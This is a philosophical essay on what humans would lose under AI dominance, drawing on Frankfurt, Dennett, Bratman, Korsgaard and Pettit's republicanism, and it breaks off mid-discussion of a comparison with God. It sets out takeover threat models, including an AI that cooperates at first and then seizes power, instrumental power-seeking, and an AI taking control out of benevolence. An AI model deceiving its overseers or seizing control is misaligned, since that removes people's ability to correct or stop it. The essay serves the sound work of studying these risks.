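# Human Agency and Personhood Under AI Dominance, and Whether Mind Uploading Could Preserve Them

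## What it would mean for AI systems to dominate humans

AI dominance is a state in which AI systems, not humans, have the final say over what happens, whether or not they treat humans well. An early description appears in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article that quotes Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence at MIT. Minsky said that if computers took charge of a country's economy or its nuclear defences, people might never get control back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. He added that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

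The quotation should be treated with caution. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, collected reasons to distrust Darrach's article. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal in which he denied quotations from it. One of the robot's builders complained that Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen, and Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said that a different quotation, which forecast human-level machines within three to eight years, was "made up". It is unclear whether he also disowned the line about pets, because Muehlhauser did not know whether anyone still had a copy of the rebuttal.

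A pet can be healthy, well fed and fond of its owner, so the line raises the question of what humans would lose if they survived in comfort under AI dominance. Darrach's informants gave two answers without separating them. Minsky talked about control, and his colleagues at Project MAC, the MIT computing laboratory, added that even without a catastrophe, a machine more intelligent than man would badly shake people's sense of their own worth. Both answers bear on agency, the power to form purposes, decide and act on them. People can lose the capacity for agency, stop exercising it, exercise it without effect, or hold it insecurely.

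Researchers no longer treat the prospect of AI dominance as remote, partly because AI systems now work for long stretches unaided. In May 2026 METR, a research organisation that compares AI systems with skilled people, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks that take a person at least sixteen hours, which is about the limit of what METR's tests can reliably measure. Forecasts still differ widely. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, found that some experts expected AI far beyond human ability as early as 2026 to 2029, while others expected ordinary automation. Sienicki and Sienicki (preprint, October 2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, cautioned that many catastrophic scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

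### Who has the final say

Suppose people and an AI system disagree about something important and neither gives way. People have the final say if they can change the system's objectives, replace it or take the decision back, however much of the work it does for them. Sienicki and Sienicki propose a similar standard, in which people can keep meaningful agency without supervising every action or understanding every part of the infrastructure. But they need a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI.

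A country could therefore let AI systems run its power grid, plan its budget and diagnose its sick without being dominated by them, as long as its parliament could order something else and the order would take effect. But formal authority may persist after effective influence has gone, so the fact that a parliament still meets and votes is not evidence against AI dominance if its votes change nothing.

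Domination by AI is different from extinction, although discussions of AI risk often conflate them. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future by three features: whether humans survive, whether they can sustain or rebuild a civilisation, and whether they have meaningful agency. A large, healthy population could be permanently powerless, while the survivors of a disaster that killed billions might still be able to recover, so the number of deaths is a poor measure of the damage to humanity's future. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no group of people anywhere would survive, given how widely humans live and how differently they depend on infrastructure, whereas anyone who predicts lasting powerlessness has to explain why the survivors could never regain their influence.

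Many writers nonetheless class both human extinction and human powerlessness as existential catastrophes, meaning the permanent destruction or drastic curtailment of humanity's potential. Sienicki and Sienicki do the same, but it seems right to add, as they do, that classing powerlessness with extinction requires a value judgement about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, and that an increase in automation does not settle that judgement.

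"Dominance" also commonly refers to one country or company leading in AI. Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the expectation that the first actor to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best human minds across all domains, will gain overwhelming power over every other actor. According to this doctrine, once AI systems do most AI research, progress compounds, and a small lead grows until rivals cannot catch up. The leader then uses its better AI to build better weapons and defences, perhaps including a defence against nuclear retaliation, and can disarm its opponents with little harm to itself. If all this came true, the losers would live under the power of other humans.

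A dictator who ruled through AI would also not be a case of AI dominance, because a human being would still decide, even though AI surveillance and policing might make revolt impossible and leave his subjects as powerless as Minsky's pets. The regime would become a case of AI dominance if the ruler lost control of the AI. According to Amadori and colleagues, the dominance doctrine and what they call the extinction doctrine differ on whether operators can keep superintelligence under control. People who expect one country to win assume that its operators can, and people who expect extinction or permanent disempowerment think that they cannot. In practice, it may be hard to tell whether a ruler is still in control. If he cannot check the AI's advice and would not dare to switch it off, he may go on signing orders for years after the AI has in effect begun to choose them.

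### How the AI treats people, and how it came to power

A dominant AI could be hostile, indifferent or benevolent. A hostile one would seek to harm or subjugate humans as an end in itself, but an AI could take over without being hostile. A system with a quite different objective may pursue it more effectively if it has more resources, keeps operating or has more freedom of action. It may therefore gain from controlling its surroundings even though it does not value control in itself. Sienicki and Sienicki say this depends largely on the system and its constraints, and they deny that every capable AI must seek power.

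Darrach had already reported a version of this idea. Programmers could make a supercomputer test each important decision for its value to human beings, but a computer that writes its own programs could write one that overrides the test, even without malice.

An indifferent AI would pursue aims that have nothing to do with human welfare, and people might not survive under it for long. Amadori and colleagues describe an extinction doctrine, which holds that nobody could regain control of superintelligent systems once they pursued goals incompatible with human values, and that the result would eventually be extinction or permanent subjugation. Any people who did survive would live in whatever space the AI's projects left them, much as foxes live in cities.

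A benevolent AI, called "friendly AI" in older texts, is a dominant AI that reliably cares about human welfare. This is the lucky case in Minsky's remark, and the most useful one for identifying what people would lose through AI dominance itself. Under a hostile or indifferent AI, fear, hunger and early death would be so bad that any separate loss of agency would be hard to identify. A benevolent AI would remove these harms, so anything people still lacked would have to be something other than safety and comfort. A reader who thinks that only safety and comfort matter will answer that these people lack nothing, and the pet comparison alone does not refute that answer.

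The AI's attitude determines how people live under its power, but not how they come under it. That could happen by two broad routes, seizure or gradual handover. In the seizure scenario that Amadori and colleagues outline, a single system behaves cooperatively at first and then suddenly takes over. In a gradual handover, people cede control as AI systems replace them across economic, political and social life. Unlike a seizure, a handover may involve no identifiable event that somebody might foresee or stop, since each transfer of authority can be sensible when people make it.

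A few paragraphs late in the 1970 article describe a handover of this kind. AI experts told Darrach that as the economy grew more complex, fiscal planners would gradually delegate nearly complete control of it to computers. The Department of Defense might have to do the same with strategy and tactics to gain speed and cut costs, and diplomats would leave their judgement to machines that simulated the Soviet state. How an AI gains power is independent of its attitude toward people. An AI might seize power out of benevolence, believing it would look after people better than they look after themselves, and people might hand over power step by step to systems that turn out to be indifferent to them.

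### When the loss is permanent

Minsky's worry that people might never get control back matters as much as the part about pets. A bad ruler whom people can remove in ten years is a different problem from a tolerable one whom they can never remove. Sienicki and Sienicki turn the worry into a definition. Humanity is permanently disempowered when it has lost both meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and, for good, every realistic means of restoring that influence. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation and a finite interruption of control are not enough to meet this definition. Humanity could also be prosperous and still be permanently disempowered.

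People can have a working off switch and still lack a "realistic" means of restoring control, if they could not bear the consequences of using it. When Darrach asked why people would not simply unplug a computer that got out of hand, Minsky replied that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its whole economy is like cutting off the country's food supply. He added that the Russians were only about three years behind in AI and would have America at their mercy if it switched its system off. People would also lack a realistic means of restoring control if doing so required skills that nobody had practised for two generations.

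The claim that humans have permanently lost power to AI systems needs more support than a long period of powerlessness. Someone who makes this claim has to show why people will remain unable to regain power.

Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to distinguish the present state of affairs from the danger of a lasting loss. The first is human influence at a given time, on a scale from zero, for no meaningful agency, to one, for strong and effective influence. They offer the scale as shorthand, with no calibration and no threshold below which people count as disempowered. It also does not show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions remain open to challenge. If a dictator commands all the AI systems and everyone else commands none, for example, an assessor has to decide whether "human influence" is high or low before any number would mean much.

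The second quantity is the probability that people avoid a lasting loss of agency, given a specified process. If a country transfers its administration to AI systems over twenty years, for example, this is the probability that its people either keep meaningful agency or lose it and later regain it. Each estimate depends on the process, period and definition of agency that the assessor chose, so estimates based on different choices cannot simply be added together.

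Human influence can be low while the outlook for it is good. In an emergency, a government might leave nearly everything to AI systems for a year, yet keep trained officials, working alternatives and a way to end the arrangement without the systems' cooperation. Another society might overrule its AI systems every day while closing the last schools that teach people to manage without them, so that human influence is high but the outlook is poor. Even a very poor outlook is a forecast and does not establish that people have already lost their influence.

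People under an AI that would give up power if asked might not be permanently disempowered, or disempowered at all. That depends on whether the AI could refuse. If it could, it would have the final say until it decided to return power, whereas people who could enforce the request would have had the final say all along. The AI might behave the same way in both cases for centuries, so people living under it would struggle to tell which case they were in.

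### Why mind uploading enters the discussion

Mind uploading means transferring or copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Most proposals assume whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as it does. The resulting digital mind is called an upload. The 1970 article contains the underlying idea as well, when Minsky tells Darrach that the brain is "just a computer that happens to be made out of meat". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had made the point more carefully in the early 1960s, in remarks that Muehlhauser reproduces. Shannon reasoned that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly, but the imitation may run much more slowly, and somebody must first describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could yet do. Uploading is relevant to AI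 dominance because it might reduce the inequality between humans and AI. If AI systems pull ahead because engineers can speed up, enlarge and copy their hardware and software, while a brain has to stay roughly as it is, then humans might close the gap by moving to the same kind of hardware. A stronger claim is that uploading is the only way humans can remain agents. For that to be true, an upload would have to be conscious, be the same person as the human it came from, and be able to grow far beyond human ability without becoming someone else. It would also have to run on a computer that nobody else could control, and the technology would have to arrive before AI dominance did.

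## Agency and personhood: what can be lost and what cannot

Whether humans can remain agents only by uploading depends on what it takes to be an agent, and philosophers disagree about that. Minsky's pets would still be agents under the least demanding accounts, while many free citizens are not agents for much of the day under the most demanding ones.

### Acting for reasons and making plans

Most philosophers of action start from a view that Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson developed in the 1950s and 1960s. On this standard conception, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, a being is an agent if it can act intentionally, which usually means acting for a reason. Suppose a woman turns on a light because she wants to see, and thereby alerts a burglar she knew nothing about. Alerting him counts as her action only because she did it by intentionally turning on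 the light, so it would not have been an action if she had alerted him by sneezing.

A further theory, about how reasons produce actions, holds that an action is intentional if the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. The words "in the right way" are needed because of cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the man on his rope. Wanting this makes him so nervous that his grip loosens. His desire caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally.

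A dog that goes to the door because it wants to go out seems to meet this standard, although Davidson thought that beliefs and desires require language. People under AI dominance would therefore almost certainly remain agents in this sense, so anyone who fears that they would lose their agency must mean something more by the word.

Planning is one candidate. Bratman (2000), in *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, lists three features that adult humans have beyond acting for a purpose. They reflect on their motives, form plans and policies in advance, and see themselves as lasting agents who begin, develop and complete long projects. In his planning theory, which goes back to Bratman (1987), an intention is part of a larger, unfinished plan. A woman who decides to study law must then work out how to pay the fees, and she can stop considering jobs that would keep her away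 from the university.

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, argues that to govern her own life over a long period, a person must govern herself at each point, and her plans must connect the choices she makes at different points. Ulysses, tied to the mast, manages his future behaviour successfully, but he does not govern himself while the sirens sing. Bratman also considers Sartre's young man, who decides to stay with his mother and then changes his mind and joins the Free French. Each decision expresses a value he holds, and he does not think either value outweighs the other. Bratman still thinks the young man governs himself less fully by switching than he would have by keeping to his first decision.

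A critic could object that a plan needs to bind only while the planner thinks the reasons strongly favour it. Bratman accepts that this weakens one of his arguments, so he adds another, based on people who act together. Two people who paint a house together each intend to do it partly through the other's intention, with plans that fit together. Someone who carries out yesterday's decision has a similar relation to her earlier self, but the analogy is only partial because she cannot influence her earlier self.

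If Bratman is right about planning, agency requires a future in which plans have some chance of being carried out. Someone who expects another person to cancel her plans at any moment can still act for reasons, but she has little reason to begin a ten-year project.

### From agents to persons

In the seventeenth century, John Locke described a person as a thinking being with reason and reflection that can consider itself the same thing at different times and places. He also called "person" a forensic term, one used to assign responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* explains that the word applies to agents who can understand a law and be happy or miserable, and that it connects them with their actions and what those actions deserve. Locke thought that beings other than humans could qualify. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Locke on Personal Identity*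 recount his traveller's tale of a parrot that converses rationally, which people might be tempted to call a person but would never call a man. Proposals for mind uploading rely on the same separation of "person" from "human", but it does not settle whether anybody would survive the transfer.

In an influential 1971 article, Harry Frankfurt argued that personhood depends on the structure of the will. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, another desire. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. Someone curious about what a heroin craving feels like may want to have the craving without wanting it to move him to act, so he has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. For Frankfurt, persons are beings who form second-order volitions. He called an agent who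 forms none a "wanton", and counted animals and small children among them. A wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants, but does not care which of his desires moves him to act.

Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who hates his addiction. He is a person because he sides against his craving, but according to a Pomona College page on Frankfurt, his will is not free because it is not the will he wants to have. A willing addict, by contrast, is glad to crave the drug. As Scanlon reads Frankfurt, the willing addict acts freely and is morally responsible for taking the drug, but he lacks free will because it is only a coincidence that he wants the desire that moves him.

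Critics asked why a second-order desire should represent the person when it is only one more desire. Frankfurt later put more weight on whether people identify wholeheartedly with their motives. Bratman relies instead on a person's settled policies about which desires to treat as reasons, since these keep the person's life coherent over time. Alfred Mele doubts that any attitude can play the agent's role, because desires don't deliberate or decide as agents do. Frankfurt (2005) also warns that the inner division created by reflection impairs spontaneity and exposes people to psychological disorders. Pets don't have this inner division, so someone might even see losing personhood as a relief.

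Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), arranges six conditions in order of dependence. The first three are being rational, having beliefs and desires, and being something others can understand by treating it as rational, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. These three depend on one another and are easy to meet. Loggers in Maine told Dennett that a young spruce "wants to spread his limbs", and within narrow limits this is a good way to predict the tree. The fourth condition, reciprocity, requires a being to take the same stance toward others and have beliefs about their beliefs. The fifth, verbal communication, depends on reciprocity because speakers intend their hearers to recognise what they are trying to do. The sixth, self-consciousness, involves questioning and persuading oneself as one would another person, and Dennett thinks Frankfurt's second-order volitions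 depend on it.

Dennett uses these abilities to explain responsibility. Only someone who is aware of what she is doing can say why she is doing it, and only someone who can give and follow reasons can be argued out of it. But he denies that anyone could show that a being fully meets the conditions. They describe an ideal that people approach, and any threshold for counting as a person would be arbitrary. When someone knowingly does wrong, the evidence of his guilt is also evidence that he was not fully rational, so doubts about personhood arise where responsibility matters most. Young, in *On Dennett's Conditions of Personhood*, objects that the resulting concept may be too broad in one sense and too narrow in another. Even so, if personhood is a matter of degree, AI dominance could reduce it without eliminating it.

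Christine Korsgaard gives choice a larger role. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (2008) compares reason and passion to the parts of a political constitution, which have different jobs, rather than to rival forces fighting for control. A movement is a person's action if it comes from the person as a whole, and not from some force at work in her. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, explains the idea with an impulse to run. An animal that feels the impulse usually just runs, but a human can notice it and ask whether to run. She needs a principle of her own to answer, and by choosing on principle she makes herself into a single agent. Jeremy, a student who drops each activity halfway through when something else catches his eye, never manages this. People have to keep unifying themselves for as long as they live.

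Chappell admires the theory but wonders whether it leaves enough room for frivolity, and whether people might sometimes be right to remain divided. He also raises the case of Gauguin, who might have unified his life best by deserting his family to paint in Tahiti. Someone can therefore be an impressive agent by the theory's standard without being a good one.

### Humans whom these accounts leave out

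Dennett wrote that society denies personhood, or at least important elements of it, to infants and some people with cognitive disabilities. Eva Kittay, a philosopher who has written extensively on disability, objects to making moral worth depend on cognitive abilities. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies* (2016) contrasts her view that moral worth is grounded in relationships with Jeff McMahan's view that it is grounded in psychological capacities. The article concludes that neither theory alone supports what its author wants to say about infants who have severe cognitive disabilities or lack the support of a family. Both positions ultimately rest on deep convictions about whom to count as a moral equal.

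Philosophers disagree about how far to trust such convictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, Kittay and others think that no argument should persuade us to accept painful and useless experiments on a person who cannot consent. McMahan would scrutinize even firm convictions, and Peter Singer gives them no authority. The dispute has roots in animal ethics. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, recalls that philosophers cited people with cognitive limitations to show that common beliefs about animals were inconsistent.

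The objection is serious if personhood is what makes someone matter, but moral status need not rest on agency. A being that can suffer has a claim not to be hurt, whether or not it can reflect on its motives. The Philosophical Salon's *How do we define what is human and what is not?* defends the view that merely being human matters. Someone who accepts either view can still use Frankfurt's and Dennett's accounts to describe abilities that most adults have and would not want to lose. People who lost those abilities under AI dominance would matter as much as before. A benevolent AI might take excellent care of people without regarding them as persons.

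### The four aspects of agency

Agency has four aspects. Capacity means having the mental abilities needed to decide and act. Exercise means using those abilities rather than leaving decisions to others. Effect means that one's choices make a difference to things that matter. Security means that nobody can take the other three away at will.

Frankfurt's and Dennett's accounts are mainly about capacity, while Bratman and Korsgaard also discuss exercise at length. Korsgaard (2019) includes effect when she defines an agent as "autonomously efficacious" in *Constitutivism and the virtues*. Security belongs more to political philosophy, especially Philip Pettit's theory of domination.

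People can exercise only the capacities they have, and a choice can have an effect only if somebody makes it. But a man who lets his wife decide everything may have a capacity he never uses, and a general who gives careful orders down a dead telephone line exercises his agency without effect. Security concerns what other people could do, so someone may have the other three aspects in full today and no security at all. Each aspect also varies from one part of life to another, so a person can have full control of her garden and no say in how her country is run.

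### The slave and the guardian

A slave with a kind master might run the estate, choose his friends and spend his evenings as he pleases. He thinks about his motives, gives reasons for what he does, and can be blamed when he does wrong. He may have the will he wants, which was Frankfurt's test for freedom of the will. His decisions matter to everyone on the estate. Courts in the American slave states tried enslaved people for crimes while the law treated them as property, so judges relied on the capacities that made these people persons.

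This slave lacks security. His master could sell him tomorrow, or die and leave him to a crueller heir, and the slave cannot prevent either. If Bratman is right about planning, the insecurity also limits what he can do now. He can plan the harvest, but a plan to grow old beside his wife depends on someone else's continued goodwill.

An adult might have a kind guardian who overrules only her bad choices. If she chooses well for forty years, the guardian never acts. Greenspan describes Frankfurt's examples of people who act for their own reasons although, unknown to them, something else would have produced the same result anyway. Frankfurt thought such people can be responsible for what they do. By the same reasoning, the woman's good choices are still her own, and she deserves credit for them.

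Even so, she has lost something. She can choose among good options, but whether she avoids the bad ones no longer depends on her, so her choices have less effect than they seem to. Her security suffers even more, because the guardian decides what counts as bad and may change the standard. She may also stop weighing risks once she learns that someone will catch every serious mistake. If so, the guardian will also have reduced her exercise of agency, even without ever interfering.

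How the guardian prevents a bad choice matters. Dennett regards mutual persuasion as a feature of the best dealings between persons. A guardian who argues a woman out of a foolish investment uses her capacity to weigh reasons, and she might win the argument. If he quietly cancels the payment, her reasons don't affect the outcome. It would also matter if she had appointed the guardian herself and could dismiss him. But if she gave up the power to dismiss him, she would be like Ulysses tied to the mast, except that her restraint would be permanent.

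### The vote that changes nothing

In a large democracy, a citizen's vote almost never decides the result, even if she votes in every election after careful thought. But the voters together choose the government, so she has a small share in a choice that has a large effect. Bratman's account of acting together helps explain this share, since people can share an intention even if none of them could carry it out alone.

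In the other situation the whole electorate decides nothing, because the real decisions happen elsewhere and would be the same whoever won the election. AI dominance could look like this, even if a constitution protected everyone's right to vote. The citizen keeps her capacity to vote, still uses it, and may be perfectly secure in her right to do so, but her vote has no effect, and the security of her right does not make up for that.

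The loss might go further, because it is difficult to intend to bring something about while believing that nothing you do will affect it. Once the citizen understands that her vote changes nothing, she can still vote out of habit or in protest, but she can hardly vote in order to govern. People who discovered that their elections decided nothing might soon stop thinking about public questions, although they could still make decisions about their work, families and friendships.

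### Wishes that someone else installed

In the last case a manipulator has installed a man's deepest wishes. The man reflects on them, approves of them and acts on them successfully. Little seems wrong on Frankfurt's account, which concerns the present structure of a person's will. Frankfurt accepted this consequence in later work. He held that a person can be responsible for acting on a new character that a manipulator has given him, because circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. He made an exception for a victim whose manipulator controls him from moment to moment, like a puppet.

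Mele argues in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) that whether people are autonomous depends partly on how they acquired their values. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she has come to value philosophy above nearly everything else. Her equally gifted colleague Beth has other interests until their dean hires brainwashers, who give her Ann's values overnight. The two women may now endorse their values equally, yet only Ann seems to be living by values of her own. According to Mele, this is because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life and left her with values she cannot practically shed. Dennett similarly says in a note that changing one's desires by taking a pill would not be the kind of self-persuasion he has in mind, because it makes no use of one's reason.

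John Christman proposed a different historical test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). A desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception and of influences that inhibit reflection. The test needs this last requirement because a competent manipulator would also make her content with being manipulated.

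Under historical accounts, it is hard to specify which histories make a person's later choices inauthentic. Parents instil values in children too young to assess them, yet few people think this makes everyone's later choices inauthentic. Another difficulty is the imaginary case of a being that comes into existence fully formed. It has no history, but its desires do not seem to belong to anyone else. Frankfurt's account avoids these problems, but it implies that sufficiently thorough manipulation does no damage to the victim's freedom.

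Frankfurt, Mele and Christman can all agree that the manipulated man is still a person. He reflects, answers questions about his reasons, and may be able to revise the wishes the manipulator installed in him. If he can revise them, he still has the capacity to form purposes, although someone else chose his present ones. If the wishes resist every argument and experience, he has lost part of that capacity. He may not notice the loss, because he exercises the rest of his agency energetically and successfully.

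Manipulators sometimes exploit a person's reasoning instead of bypassing it. Dennett describes a forger's trick of drilling a hole through a fake antique table. An expert buyer assumes that nobody would make such a hole without a purpose, concludes that the table must once have been used in somebody's home, and buys it. The trick succeeds because the buyer reasons well enough to draw that conclusion. A ruler who controlled what people could learn might lead them to almost any conclusion in this way, without damaging their ability to reason.

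People can also acquire suspect wishes without a manipulator. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), describes how adaptive preferences form when people unconsciously stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from learning through experience that one dislikes something. A sign that a preference is adaptive is that it tends to reverse when the option becomes available again.

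The contented slave and the comfortable pet may have adapted in this way, so their contentment is weak evidence that they have lost nothing. But not every contented subordinate is deceived, because people also accept limits for good reasons, and some never wanted power. Elster's work suggests a test, which is to give people the option they lack and see what they choose. Under permanent AI dominance this test would be impossible, because nobody could restore the option of human control.

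### What subordination leaves intact

The slave, the woman with a guardian and the voter all keep the capacities that Frankfurt and Dennett describe, because being under someone's power does not in itself stop anyone from reflecting on motives or giving reasons. Subordination therefore does not by itself end personhood as a capacity, although it can stop people from exercising that capacity, deprive its exercise of effect, or leave it insecure.

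This seems to hold even if being a person depends partly on how others treat you, as it does under Dennett's conditions. Someone could object that a ruler might then end people's personhood by treating them as animals. Dennett's definition of the intentional stance, however, requires only that taking it would work. Refusing to treat people as rational does not make them any less predictable as rational beings, and they can go on treating each other as persons. Dennett also says that creatures are persons only to the extent that justice appears in their dealings, which counts against an unjust ruler at least as much as against his subjects.

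Korsgaard's theory raises a more serious difficulty. If people make themselves agents by choosing, those who no longer choose are no longer agents, even if they still have the ability. The slave is still an agent on this theory because he makes choices every day, but people who left every decision to an AI might not be. Even on less demanding accounts, their abilities could decline from lack of practice, and their children might never acquire them.

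Manipulation is a more direct threat, because it can corrupt the capacity on which the other aspects depend. If an AI could rewrite people's wishes and nobody could stop it, it would affect the agency even of people it never manipulated, because they would keep their own purposes only with its permission.

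## Freedom under a benevolent AI ruler

Republicanism, a tradition of political thought that dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to any modern party, holds that people are not free if they can do as they like only with somebody else's permission. Under a benevolent AI ruler, people would live by permission, however generous, so the theory of the philosopher Philip Pettit, republicanism's best-known contemporary defender, gives them a reason to object even if they never suffer.

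### Domination without interference

Under Isaiah Berlin's influential definition of "negative" liberty, people are free to the extent that nobody prevents them from doing what they could otherwise do. By that definition, a slave is free as long as his kind master leaves him alone. Pettit instead compares the slave to a horse whose rider has let the reins go slack. The horse goes where it likes, but the rider can stop it at any moment.

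In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defines one party as dominating another to the extent that it is able to interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could otherwise make. A kind master who never interferes still dominates, because he is able to interfere. Domination also varies in extent, because the definition refers to particular choices. An employer might dominate a worker in her choice of hours but not in her choice of husband.

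Interference is arbitrary if it depends on the interferer's judgement alone and nothing forces him to respect other people's interests as they see them. Pettit's test is whether the people affected could effectively contest the decision. Taxes interfere with nearly everyone, but in a democracy citizens can challenge them in court, argue against them in public and vote out the government, so taxes need not be domination.

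In later work, Pettit writes of "uncontrolled" rather than arbitrary interference. Simpson (2017), a critic of the theory, illustrates the idea in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* with a man who wants to drink less. The man gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes him promise to return it only at a day's notice. The friend then interferes with the man's drinking, but on the man's own terms. If the friend kept the key on his own initiative, he would dominate the man, even if he meant well.

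Pettit also offers a rough practical check, the "eyeball test". People have enough protection from one another if they can look each other in the eye without reason for the fear or deference that a power to interfere might inspire. A poor citizen can pass the test in front of a rich one, but a wife who flatters her husband to avoid his temper fails it, even if he has not lost it for years.

### Whether software can dominate people

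Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that advertising and social media algorithms already dominate their users. A man secretly shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that advertisements for rings don't appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. He has changed his behaviour to suit an algorithm, much as a slave flatters his master, even though nobody has stopped him from doing anything. Hamilton also describes how Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, who had no say in whether the company would block the posts. He acknowledges research that has eased some fears about social media's effects, but thinks the companies' power reduces freedom even when they don't use it.

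The Rohingya case is a better example than the advertisements, which would spoil the surprise by accident. Hamilton himself says that accidental interference, such as taking a stranger's favourite seat on a train, is not an injustice. In Myanmar, identifiable people, the company's executives, had a decision to make, and the people it affected could not hold them to account. The executives exercised their power through the algorithm.

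Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that rule by algorithm could reduce domination because an algorithm has no will to impose, leaves officials less discretion, and is not swayed by hunger or pride. But they say citizens must have equal influence over the people who run the system and be able to contest its decisions. Otherwise, the algorithm will merely transmit its makers' will.

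If Sparks and Jayaram are right, only an agent can dominate people. A system with no purposes of its own might leave people as helpless as a drought does, but they would not depend on its permission. The republican objection to AI rule therefore applies to an AI that forms aims and chooses how to pursue them, which is how most writers imagine a superintelligence.

### Why benevolence might not be enough

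Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to Minsky's remark about pets. His argument runs as follows:

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. An agent dominates people if it is able to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, whether or not it wants to.
3. A superintelligent AI would be able to interfere in people's choices, and they could not stop it.
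4. Benevolence would affect what the AI wanted to do, but not what it was able to do.
5. Therefore even a benevolent superintelligence would dominate people, and they would be unfree.

Sparrow takes the claim about the AI's power from writers who worry about superintelligence, such as Nick Bostrom. He says he struggles to form an opinion on whether such a system will ever exist. He argues that if people expect superintelligence and hope to make it safe by making it kind, they are hoping for a kind master, and he concludes that they should reconsider AI research altogether.

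Sparrow also says that people living under such a master would have an incentive to pander to it, just as dogs and cats work to please their owners. They would find it harder to make plans while wondering how the AI might respond, as a slave does when he hopes to grow old beside his wife. These harms depend on people being anxious, and after several generations of perfect treatment they might not be. Sparrow replies that even people without fear would know they survived only because the AI allowed it. Some people would not mind. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in 2015 that we want to be the family pet and be looked after all the time.

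An AI might try to avoid domination by consulting people, listening to their deliberations and then carrying out their wishes, as a civil service does. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since people can certainly use AI as a tool. But he thinks a free people's government must be "hostage to reason". It must justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop it if its reasons fail to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could give excellent reasons and listen with endless patience, but it would face no consequences if it stopped listening, so the people it consulted would only be advisers whom it could dismiss.

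Engineers might instead build an AI that never wants to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this possibility pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He answers that if such an AI did want to harm people, it could, so they would still be subject to its will. To be free, people would need an AI that *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. He doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence this way, and wonders whether a being with hardwired desires would really be an agent. If the AI's idea of people's interests came to differ from their own, fixed motives would also be dangerous, because nobody could change them.

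Pettit's theory seems more open than Sparrow allows to the possibility of freedom under a benevolent AI. Simpson notes that Pettit counts an inner restraint as a real check on power if it makes a person unable to act, as a phobia does. A man who cannot bring himself to touch a knife does not dominate his neighbours by owning one, even though he could stab them if he wanted to. Perhaps an AI that is incapable of wanting to harm people does not dominate them either.

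But an AI designed never to want to harm people might still move a family out of a flood-prone village against their will, for their own good, and Pettit counts such paternalism as domination. To satisfy a republican such as Pettit, the AI would have to be unable to override people at all. It would then no longer have the final say, which would end AI dominance.

### The comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, agrees that a benevolent superintelligence would dominate people but doubts that this would be so bad. As he restates Sparrow's argument, we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us. A benevolent superintelligence would dominate us because it could interfere arbitrarily in our choices. Therefore, we should not want one to exist.

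Luck then replaces the AI with God. If the argument is sound, it seems to follow that we should not want God to exist, whether or not we believe that God does. Many people would find this conclusion unacceptable, including some who have no religious belief. Luck's comparison requires only a God who is at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the AI and who could intervene in the world. God need not ever intervene, because Pettit's definition concerns the ability to do so. A defender of Sparrow could try to avoid the conclusion by finding a relevant difference between God and the AI, and Luck considers four possible differences.

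One is God's goodness. A perfectly good being would interfere only for the best, and an omniscient one would know people's interests better than they do. But Sparrow argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Better knowledge would make such a ruler's judgments more accurate, but it would not give anyone control over him.

God might consult people before doing anything drastic, such as flooding the world, and a ruling AI could do the same. People could not remove either ruler from power. If the ability to overthrow a government is the ultimate check on it, people have even less of a check on God than they would have on an AI.

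The third candidate concerns Sparrow's doubt that a being with hardwired limits on its desires could be an agent. Luck points out that a decent person cannot genuinely want to torture a child for fun, but is still fully an agent. God, on the usual philosophical conception, cannot have any immoral or irrational desire, yet philosophers of religion generally regard God as an agent. An AI that could not want to be unfriendly might be an agent too.

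The eyeball test does not separate the two cases either, because people could not meet a superintelligence as an equal and are even less able to meet God as one.

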